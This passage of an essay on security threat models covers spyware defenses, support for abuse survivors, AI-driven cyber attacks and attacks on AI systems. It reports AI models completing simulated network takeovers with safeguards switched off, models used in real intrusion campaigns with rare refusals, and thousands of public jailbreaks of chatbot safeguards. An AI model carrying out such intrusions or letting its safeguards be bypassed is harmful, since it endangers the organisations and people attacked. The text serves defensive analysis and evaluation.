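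Installing updates still stops some of these attacks. In November 2026 the security company Sekoia described attackers who had planted code on websites that their targets were likely to visit. The code ran whichever attack matched the visitor's phone and browser. Every flaw it used already had a fix, so fully updated phones were safe, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026).

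### What journalists and activists do

*SoK* (Warford, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) reviews 85 papers about at-risk users, including several on journalists and activists. Attackers may target a journalist to get her documents or to reach her sources. Some journalists get help from an institution. For example, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists provided security tools for reporters working on the Panama Papers, a large leak of financial records.

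Activists often rely on people more than on software. Some meet newcomers in person, or ask someone they both trust to vouch for them, before adding them to a sensitive group chat. This protects against informers, who could read the encrypted messages once added. Others make their political views public so that nobody can use a leak against them. Neither practice would have helped when Sudan's government shut down the mobile data network in 2019 to make organizing harder.

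Warford and colleagues listed these practices but did not test them, and they warn that some may not work. The studies also focus mostly on Western countries, especially the US, so they may miss what activists do under governments that use spyware heavily.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for people who may face sophisticated attacks. It reduces the amount of complicated data that a stranger can make an iPhone process. The phone blocks link previews, most types of message attachment and some web technologies. It also blocks FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days, and it won't use 2G or 3G networks or connect to a computer while locked. Lockdown Mode is close to what Green wanted from Apple in 2021, except that it turns features off for a few users instead of rewriting them for everyone.

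In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's security lab, said he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many targets use Lockdown Mode. Suppose 2% do, and researchers have found 50 infected phones. Even if Lockdown Mode did nothing, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 50 had it switched on. With 300, the chance would be about 0.2%. Researchers may also miss infections that leave no traces.

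Citizen Lab confirmed at least two cases in which Lockdown Mode blocked an attack, one with Pegasus and one with Predator. Google researchers also found spyware programmed to stop running if it detected Lockdown Mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces.

Giving up makes sense for an attacker who wants to keep using an expensive method. Suppose a way into iPhones costs $2 million and works until someone discovers it. If each attack on an ordinary phone has a 0.5% chance of exposing the method, it lasts an average of 200 attacks, at $10,000 each. If the chance is 10% on a phone in Lockdown Mode, a method used only on such phones lasts an average of ten attacks, at $200,000 each. The attacker may then prefer to save the method for other targets, even when the attack might have worked.

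The security company Calif has since claimed to have broken into an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. On November 3, 2026, it posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in which the user accepts a malicious PDF through AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files between nearby devices. The phone stayed compromised after an update to iOS 27.2, according to Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video*. As of November 8, Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded.

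BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* calls the video the first confirmation that the mode can be fooled, but an unexplained video can't confirm that. If the claim is true, a skilled enough attacker can get past Lockdown Mode when the target accepts a file. That is still harder to carry out than an attack that needs no action by the target. Such an attack also wouldn't contradict Apple's March statement, which was about commercial spyware attacks on real victims. Calif says it reports such flaws to Apple, and BGR thought a later update, iOS 27.2.1, might have fixed this one.

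The mode makes a phone less usable. BGR says it makes a phone "almost completely unusable", while a MacRumors reader who had tried it thought the loss of functionality was smaller than people expect. An at-risk user can turn it on for a week to see how much it affects her own phone use.

### Memory protection, stronger logins and separate phones

Many attacks on phones trick a program into using memory it shouldn't. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in 2025, gives each piece of memory one of 16 possible tags, and a program can use that memory only with the matching tag. An attacker who has to guess succeeds about once in 16 tries, and gets three independent guesses right about once in 4,096. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, which may leave evidence. Unlike Lockdown Mode, this protection requires nothing of the user. It doesn't help if the attacker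 can learn the tags or use a flaw unrelated to memory. Calif's attack was on a newer model, so if its claim holds up, the attack presumably got past this protection too.

Google uses the name Advanced Protection for both an account program and a newer Android setting. The account program requires a passkey or a physical security key at login. Both resist phishing, as do the login methods that US agencies had to adopt. The program does little against spyware already on the phone, which can read the mailbox after the owner has signed in. The Android setting, available since 2025, blocks apps from outside official stores, turns off 2G and uses memory tagging on phones that support it. The two blocked attacks that Citizen Lab reported were on Apple devices, so they don't show how well Google's setting works.

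Disappearing messages limit what an attacker gets after breaking in. If a reporter exchanges 20 messages a day with a source, after three years her phone holds 21,900 if she keeps them all, or 140 if they delete themselves after a week. Spyware that then runs for 30 days would also get the 600 new messages, for a total of about 740 instead of 22,500. Either person can still copy a message before it disappears.

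A reporter can apply the "assume breach" rule by using a second phone for only one source. If an attacker infects the phone whose number is on her website, he still can't read the messages on the second one. The second phone protects her much less if she carries both, because the infected one can record what she says and reveal where she goes.

### Attackers who know the password

Abusive partners rarely need the techniques that these defenses block. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups in New York with 39 survivors of intimate partner violence and interviewed 50 professionals who help them. Most of the attacks they heard about needed no advanced skill.

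Researchers call one common attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who signs in as the victim and uses only the ordinary user interface (UI), such as menus and buttons. He may open her photos, read her messages, or track her with a feature meant for finding a lost phone. The software can't easily detect this because he has the right password and does nothing she couldn't do herself.

Some abusers own the devices or accounts they attack. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victims' phones, and 27 described abusers who controlled victims' accounts, often through a shared phone plan. In at least ten cases, the abuser had given a phone to a child. A mother may have no right to take such a phone away, even if the abuser can use it to find out where the child lives.

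Others use what they know about the victim. Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared passwords while the relationship was still good. Another 26 reported "hacking", which usually meant guessing a password or answering a security question about the victim's life. Participants confirmed spyware in only three cases, although 15 suspected it.

These numbers are counts of participants who raised a subject, so they don't measure how common each attack is. All the survivors were women, and most had left the relationship. But the study is convincing about the kind of threat they faced, and the strong passwords that Mickens recommended do little against it.

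Freed and colleagues wanted designers to review new features from an abuser's point of view. For example, an app that shows a user's recent locations on its opening screen lets anyone who picks up her phone see where she has been, and most users would hardly miss the feature. The researchers also considered a second, secret password that would open a harmless set of files, but they doubted it would work well because an abuser might notice the software and a frightened victim might struggle to use it.

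### A clinic for survivors

In *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019) describe a service in which trained technologists meet survivors in person. They refined it with 56 professionals, including social workers, police officers and lawyers, then tested it for six months at New York City's Family Justice Centers.

A case manager or another professional refers the survivor, whom the clinic calls a client. The consultation then has three parts:

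1. The consultant asks what worries the client most and lets her lead the conversation. A questionnaire reminds the consultant of subjects she may not raise, such as who pays for the phone. The consultant also draws a map of her devices, accounts and family members, which can reveal an indirect route such as a child's tablet.
2. The consultant checks her devices and accounts. A program called ISDi looks for suspicious apps over a USB cable, using lists of more than 500 iPhone apps and 5,000 Android apps. The consultant checks settings by hand, including which devices can sign in to her accounts.
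3. The consultant explains what might be happening and what she could change. She plans for her safety with a professional who knows her history before she changes anything.

The cable matters because an abuser may be monitoring the phone. Havron and colleagues tested ISDi with six spyware apps, and five gave the abuser no way to tell that anyone had scanned the phone. The sixth could send him a log of the USB connection, but the log wouldn't prove a scan had taken place.

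The clinic saw 44 clients, who brought 105 devices. It found security problems for 23 of them:

| Problem | Clients |
|---|---|
| Password the abuser might know or guess | 14 |
| Unknown devices with access to an account | 12 |
| Shared family or phone plan | 4 |
| Possible spyware | 3 |
| Device with its built-in restrictions removed | 1 |

Some clients had more than one problem. ISDi flagged 79 apps, but 61 were ordinary tools such as phone finders, and clients recognized all but one of these. The other 18 were false alarms. If the clinic had only scanned for spyware, it would have missed most of what it found.

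The consultants found no problem for 19 clients, many of whom left visibly relieved, and couldn't explain what two others were experiencing. For most of the 23 clients with a problem, they found a plausible way in but didn't prove that the abuser had used it. Havron and colleagues didn't measure whether abusers had less access afterwards. The sample was small, and only one client still lived with the abuser. Even so, the clinic gave about half its clients a specific problem to work on, whereas advisers had often assumed that a phone behaving strangely had spyware on it.

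### When a new password makes things worse

Changing a password helps only if the abuser has no other way in. If a woman changes her email password and saves the new one in a note that syncs to her online storage, a former husband who can still open the storage account can read it the same day. Three of the clinic's clients kept lists of passwords in files that synced to compromised accounts, and several emailed new passwords to themselves through accounts their abusers might be reading.

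An abuser may also control the way back into an account. One survivor's abuser had set up her Facebook account to send login codes to a phone number he held. Security experts recommend such codes as a second proof of identity, but here they kept the owner out. At least seven survivors told Freed and colleagues that the abuser always got back in, no matter what they changed or what new accounts they opened.

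If the new password does work, he will notice. Losing access may make him violent, particularly if he has used it to control her. Participants in the 2018 study also said that online harassment often began or got worse after a separation, and an attorney described a client who put up with it because she feared reporting it would put her in more danger. A paralegal told the clinic's designers that it would sometimes be better to leave spyware on the phone for a while, and sometimes to remove it immediately.

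Shutting the attacker out can cause the worst outcome on the list here, even though it counts as a success in an ordinary threat model. The safest time for the woman to change a password may therefore be after she has somewhere else to stay.

### Questions that fit a plan to one person

Warford and colleagues found ten circumstances that raise a person's risk, across 31 groups that included refugees, teachers and hospital staff. An adviser can turn each one into a question:

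| Risk factor | A question to ask |
|---|---|
| Legal or political situation | Could the government seize your phone or compel your phone company to help? |
| Oppression or stigma | Would it harm you if someone revealed something about you? |
| Social expectations | Does your family expect you to share your phone? |
| Relationship with the attacker | What does this person know about you, and what can they pick up? |
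| Reliance on someone else | Who helps you with your accounts? |
| Access to other at-risk people | Whom could someone reach through you? |
| Prominence | Do strangers know your name? |
| Lack of money or time | Could you replace your phone this week? |
| Unmet accessibility needs | Can you read and use the security settings? |
| Access to something sensitive | What do you hold that others want? |

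The factors can make each other worse. A transgender person may face harassment from strangers, and if she becomes a well-known activist, some people may also target her specifically. A survivor may know she needs a new phone but be unable to afford one.

The table helps an adviser find threats but doesn't rank them, and going through it in order may not work well with a frightened person. Professionals told the clinic's designers that clients feel more in control when they lead the conversation. *Navigating Traumatic Stress Reactions During Computer Security Interventions* draws on interviews with consultants at three such clinics and transcripts from one. It found that clients' stress reactions affect the consultations. An adviser might therefore settle one urgent problem and leave the rest for another day.

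### A plan for a reporter

Suppose a reporter is investigating payments to police commanders. One source is a clerk at the interior ministry, and the government is known to buy spyware. The clerk's identity matters most, because he could go to prison. She can accept some inconvenience but has to be able to receive documents from strangers. Her plan might be:

1. She keeps her everyday phone updated and in Lockdown Mode, and protects her email with a security key.
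2. She opens strangers' documents on a laptop that holds nothing about the clerk, since Lockdown Mode blocks most attachments on her phone.
3. She uses a second phone only for the clerk, also in Lockdown Mode, with messages that disappear after a day. He needs similar protection, because his phone holds a copy of every message.
4. They discuss the most dangerous matters in person, with no phones nearby.
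5. If Apple warns her about spyware, she stops using the phone for sensitive work. She doesn't erase it, so that Citizen Lab or Amnesty can examine it.

The second phone and the short timer are there in case Lockdown Mode fails. An attacker who infects her everyday phone learns a lot about her work but doesn't get her messages with the clerk. The ministry may still identify the clerk from its own records of who opened the files.

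### A plan for a survivor

Havron and colleagues describe a typical client they call Carol. She has left her husband and has a court order against him, but their two children live with him part of the time. He bought spyware with their joint credit card, locked her out of her old email account and posted her private photos. She has a new iPhone, an older one he bought her, an iPad he bought for the children, and two Android phones the children use. She also needs social media for her job in sales.

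Applied to her, the clinic's approach might produce this plan:

1. She and her case manager discuss how he is likely to react to losing access, and where she and the children will be when it happens.
2. She photographs the card statement and any of his devices on her accounts' login lists. She may need this evidence in the custody case.
3. On the new iPhone, she checks that her new email account has no recovery address, phone number or device of his. She then chooses passwords he couldn't guess and makes this account the recovery address for her others.
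4. She stops using the old iPhone and the iPad for anything private. If a sudden silence would alarm him, she may keep using the old phone for harmless things for a while.
5. She keeps her accounts off the children's phones and assumes that he can see where those phones are.
6. She keeps her work profiles, removes any logins she doesn't recognize and avoids posting where she is.

Carol's plan omits Lockdown Mode because it wouldn't stop her attacker from signing in to her accounts with her password. Disappearing messages could delete threats that she needs to show a judge.

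The plan would also be different if she still lived with him. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' experience into phases of physical control, escape and life apart. During the physical control phase, he can pick up any new phone and demand its password, so she might do better to leave her own phone unchanged and plan her departure on a computer at a Family Justice Center.

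### What higher costs have achieved

Making attacks more expensive hasn't driven the spyware companies out of business. Green hoped in 2021 that only a few very rich governments would be able to afford attacks like Pegasus. Five years later, someone used Pegasus on a university rector. Nobody outside the industry knows how many people it would have infected if phones had stayed as they were, so its continued use doesn't prove that the extra cost achieved nothing.

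Lockdown Mode, a free setting, has stopped at least two attacks by products that governments buy, and some spyware stops the attack when it detects the mode. These cases are evidence against the claim that defense against such attackers is futile. The mode might still fail next time, so a source who would be killed if exposed shouldn't depend on it.

Price matters much less to an abusive partner, who may need only a few minutes with the phone. Removing his access, one account or device at a time, helps against him, but the main drawback may be the risk to the survivor. The clinic showed that a trained person can often find that access in a meeting of two hours or less. Havron and colleagues left to later research whether abusers get into fewer accounts as a result.

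## Whether AI makes capable attacks cheap

Much of the case for ignoring skilled attackers depends on skilled attacks being expensive. In Herley's account, criminals pass over most people because every attempt costs something, and Mickens could treat the Mossad as a separate problem because few others had its abilities. AI models can now do some of the work that used to require a skilled person. If that work becomes cheap enough, people who could once assume they weren't targets may no longer be able to.

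### What a cheaper attempt does to targeting

Under Herley's condition, an attacker makes money only if he is at least T/d times as likely to pick a given viable person as a given non-viable one. T is the share of attempts that must succeed and d is the share of people worth attacking. Suppose a success brings in $1,000 and one person in 100,000 is viable. (The prices are invented.)

| Cost per attempt | Share that must succeed | Ratio the attacker needs |
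|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 10 | about 10,000 |
| $1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| 10 cents | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |

The mammogram Herley describes has a true-positive rate about 14.5 times its false-positive rate. An attacker whose test for viable targets was that good would lose money at $1 an attempt but make a profit at 10 cents. In the country of 200 million people, 2,000 of them viable, he would spend $1.3 million attacking about 13 million people and take $1.88 million from the 1,880 he robbed, a profit of about $580,000. At $100 an attempt, Herley's example test would have let him rob fewer than 20 people.

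AI could also raise the ratio an attacker can reach, since a model can read public information about a person faster than the attacker can. But it doesn't obviously help a thief get money out of a bank. If money mules and other expenses took $600 of every $1,000 stolen, an attacker paying 10 cents an attempt would need a ratio of 25, and one using the mammogram-quality test would lose money again.

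### When little-used software becomes worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. In their simplified model, as the blogger lucavauda describes it in *Failure got cheap*, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack that uses it.

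Suppose each victim is worth $10 to an attacker, and finding and using a flaw costs $100,000. Attacking a program with five million users could bring in $50 million, well above the cost. Attacking a specialized program with 2,000 users could bring in only $20,000, so the attacker would lose $80,000. Users of such small programs have been safe mainly because skilled attackers haven't bothered to look for flaws in them. If a language model reduces the cost to $1,000, attacking the small program yields a profit of $19,000, and there are thousands of programs like it.

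Carlini and colleagues also expected attackers to tailor attacks to each user, which would undermine the protection that Florêncio and Herley found users get from being one of many. If a model could look for each person's weakest link for a few cents, that link would matter for ordinary people too. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely, but expected the incentive to use them to grow as models got cheaper.

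According to lucavauda, the number of attempts an attacker can afford matters more than which targets become profitable. In lucavauda's example, about 1,000 runs of Claude Mythos Preview, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. The AI developer Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, as lucavauda points out, and no number of them will get an attacker past a step the model can't do at all.

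### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

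A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. But the later version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step network in 3 of 10, so the ability wasn't confined to one company.

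AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the test tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

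These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The models started with access to the networks, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 10% chance of alerting a defender, an intruder would complete them all unnoticed only about 3% of the time. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

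AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that two OpenAI models had done so in every run they completed:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
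|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be luck, but the test had important limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and one of the usual Windows defenses was off for technical reasons. It was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6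 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore better evidence about what an intruder can do inside a network than about whether one can get in.

Even so, $168 is very little money. If a criminal spent that much on an attempt against each of the 1,000 companies that hold data worth $5,000 apiece to him, he would profit as long as more than about one attempt in 30 succeeded. His real costs would be higher, because he would also have to get into each network, avoid its defenders and sell the data.

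Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the cost estimates in an old attack tree.

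### How long the best models stay out of reach

Developers can monitor who uses their models and refuse dangerous requests. They lose this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

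The gap is wider on the hardest work. In July 2026 British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks. On the 32-step network it averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, according to lucavauda. Its average was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But in a separate test of 41 software flaws, leading American models achieved the most serious kind of result for 20, and Kimi K3 for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive work.

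Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra to appear in 2027. Restricting a model therefore seems to delay wider access by months, so a product that will be used for five years should have defenses that don't depend on the restriction.

### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's Claude model in an espionage campaign. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, the attackers automated 80 to 90% of the operation. If staff time was what limited the number of operations, and people had to do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many.

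But GTG-1002 was probably backed by the Chinese state, so the campaign shows a capable attacker becoming more productive, not a weak attacker becoming capable. Two other cases bear more directly on whether skill stays scarce:

- One person used AI to break into nine Mexican government organizations in under two months and copied hundreds of millions of citizens' records. He was a capable operator who directed every stage himself.
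- Another lone hacker broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes him as not very skilled, and so careless that investigators found his résumé on the computer he was using. He often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, one of his two models flagged a single violation of its rules and the other flagged nine.

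The NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which broke into systems or took services offline. On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX, a free program built to test network security by directing AI models through a series of tasks. Some intruders had gained privileged access in less than three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Another tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organizations, though the FBI did not confirm breaches at that many organizations.

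The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the attackers mostly used cheap models, and that Amazon found one group paying for its AI with stolen access keys. Both details matter for Herley's condition, since another attempt cost that group almost nothing in AI fees. The security company CrowdStrike also reported that a Chinese group using ARTEX had breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

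The FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, but that doesn't establish that novices did most of the damage. With moderate confidence, Amazon attributed the activity it saw to several groups linked to China.

### Skills and defenses that remain expensive

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the strongest case against alarm, arguing that AI has mainly made existing methods faster and cheaper. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most used familiar methods. Such an increase can also occur when existing attackers adopt AI, even if no more people are attacked.

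CSIS accepts CrowdStrike's assessment that mid-level groups, such as ransomware gangs and North Korea's hackers, gain the most from AI. They know enough to check and use a model's output, but had lacked the people to work at the speed and scale AI allows. States could already do most of this without AI. Novices often can't recognize a model's mistakes, and criminal AI tools that sell for as little as $300 produce code with significant errors.

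The hacker who broke into 14 companies is evidence that a novice can sometimes manage without that expertise. One case can't establish how often this happens. Investigators had his files only because he was careless, and nobody counts the novices who tried the same thing and failed. The CSIS finding is not very reassuring for a company's threat model. Mid-level groups want money and attack many kinds of victims, so an ordinary company is more likely to be attacked by them than by a foreign intelligence agency.

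American officials agree with CSIS about attackers' methods. CISA said programs like ARTEX don't change those methods or the weaknesses attackers target, but do increase the number of organizations attacked (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The NCSC found the same in Britain, where attackers were using simple weaknesses that organizations had left in place for years. Such weaknesses might once have gone unnoticed for years, but attackers can now find them within minutes (UA.News, *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*).

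This only partly confirms Carlini and colleagues' prediction. Attackers are reaching neglected systems because searching now takes little effort, but the NCSC did not see them discovering new flaws in little-used software. This also means that basic precautions, such as strong logins and exposing few systems to the internet, still work against much of what attackers are doing with AI, because they leave attackers less to find.

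Attacks on the best-defended products are still expensive. lucavauda notes that one broker offers up to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone. An offer that high suggests buyers can't yet get the same thing from a language model for a few thousand dollars. Prices can lag behind technology, though, and a falling offer would be an early sign that high prices were becoming less of a protection.

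### Defenders have the models too

A company can use the same models to find its weaknesses before attackers do. Professional testers are too expensive for most organizations, but at $168 a run, a monthly test would cost about $2,000 a year. That would leave the dental practice about $1,000 of its $3,000 to fix what the tests found. The practice might also be unable to run the tests, because AISI used versions of the models without the safeguards that limit what public versions will do.

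Software makers gain more, because one fix can protect every user. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, and the company gave large technology companies early access to fix their products. Users of a phone that updates itself may therefore end up safer, but the 2,000 users of a specialized program may not, because its maker may lack both access to the best models and the staff to fix the flaws they find.

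Operators must also install the repairs. IAPS cites data in which the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. It also cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment, such as power and water systems, in which only 15% installed updates at least monthly. An operator that updates every three months would complete only one or two rounds of updates before open-weight models caught up with today's closed ones, so finding flaws faster could leave it worse off.

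### Evidence that would settle the question for ordinary users

Nearly all this evidence concerns organizations. The 67,000 South Koreans lost their data because a financial institution held it, and nothing suggests that anyone attacked them one by one. Nobody has published figures that show whether attackers now give ordinary people the individual attention that only chosen targets used to get.

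A yearly survey could show whether attacks tailored to individuals are becoming more common. Researchers would have to check a random sample of people for such attacks, rather than only people who already suspect one. If one person in 100,000 faced a tailored attack each year, a sample of 10,000 would usually contain none. If the figure rose to one in 100, the sample would contain about 100. The survey would miss a small increase, but it would almost certainly detect the one implied by the 10-cent row of the table.

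Decoys would help researchers count attacks that people never notice. Amazon recorded ARTEX activity on systems it had set up to attract attackers. Researchers could create accounts for fictional people with ordinary jobs and little money, and count how often an attacker researches one of them before attacking. A rise in generic phishing wouldn't be evidence that capable attacks had become cheap, because scalable attacks already reached everyone.

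Investigators could also record how many users each attacked program has. If Carlini and colleagues are right, a growing share of attacks should use new flaws in programs with only a few thousand users. Attackers' own records would also be useful if they included the cost of failed attempts. Herley's condition depends on the average cost of all attempts, and a test like AISI's measures only the cost of the AI.

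In the year to August 31, 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just before the rise the NCSC noticed in September, so the next annual figures will allow a comparison, though they will still depend on who chooses to report. IAPS wants the US government to set up a bureau of cyber statistics, partly to find out whether better models lead to more incidents.

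## Which outside attackers AI developers should plan for

Outsiders can feed an AI system inputs that make it fail, persuade it to help them do harm, or steal the model itself. Developers have to judge how capable these outsiders are. For years, researchers studying attacks on AI assumed attackers who were far more capable than most real ones.

### Attackers with a copy of the model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Interest in these examples grew after researchers reported in 2013 that they could make an image-recognition model mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice.

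A simplified model shows why such small changes work. Suppose it detects stop signs by multiplying each of a picture's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, reducing it by 5. If he had to guess the directions, most of his changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.05.

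Real models are more complicated, but someone with a copy can still calculate which way to change each pixel. Together, these directions make up the gradient. Researchers call full access to a model "white-box" access. An attacker with "black-box" access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

Researchers had good reason to assume white-box access, because defenses that looked strong kept failing against better attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them. Some defenses had only blocked the standard methods of computing a gradient, and new methods worked against them.

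In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that most papers on defenses against adversarial examples studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. One of their examples is a man who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast. His viewers will put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed off a television screen, so he can alter the video in ways they notice.

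They wanted researchers to specify the attacker's goal, what he knows about the model, what he can change, and whether he acts before or after the defender. The order matters because a defender who sees the attacker's method first can collect examples of it and retrain the model. Most of the papers assumed the defender had to commit first and then withstand every possible attack.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached a similar conclusion after attacking machine learning systems with millions of users. Although they had full access to the systems, they found that much simpler attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Even an attacker with complete knowledge of a system seldom succeeded on the first try, so the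 team suggested that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs.

Nicholas Carlini had broken many defenses against adversarial examples. In a talk, he told his colleagues that they were now very good at generating these examples and should attack real systems, such as content filters and malware detectors, under realistic threat models (Carlini, 2021).

### What real attackers were doing

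*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used a gradient. The paper also examined data from a security company's phishing website detector, which had given uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

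Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by how many times the attacker queries the model, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning and found only three that gave any cost in dollars. They recommended basing threat models on cost, and argued that a defense is valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

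They admitted they couldn't yet prove the claim in their title. An incident database contains only failures that somebody noticed, and a filter that wrongly lets something through may never produce a complaint. Even so, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders usually can't query the model.

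Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could reach, and compared the answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. Each attack was possible against some of the systems, but the research was often too generous to the attacker:

- Outsiders had the access they would need for a white-box attack with altered inputs in 4.1% of cases, and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.
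- About 72% of respondents said outsiders couldn't access the training data. Most studies of "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts that data, assumed he could change 10% to 30% of it.
- Of 11 black-box attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 37% allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% allowed any number.

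These figures may make the systems look safer than they were. Almost half the respondents said they had adapted another organization's model. If the original model is public, an attacker can use its gradients to craft inputs that sometimes also work against the adapted version. The survey also left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so its results don't describe the systems that most people now think of as AI.

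### Chatbots let everyone query the model

A public chatbot accepts almost any text from almost anyone. Attackers can reword a request until one version works, so they don't need the model's gradients. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that asked the public for inputs that would get around models' safeguards and collected more than 60,000 that succeeded.

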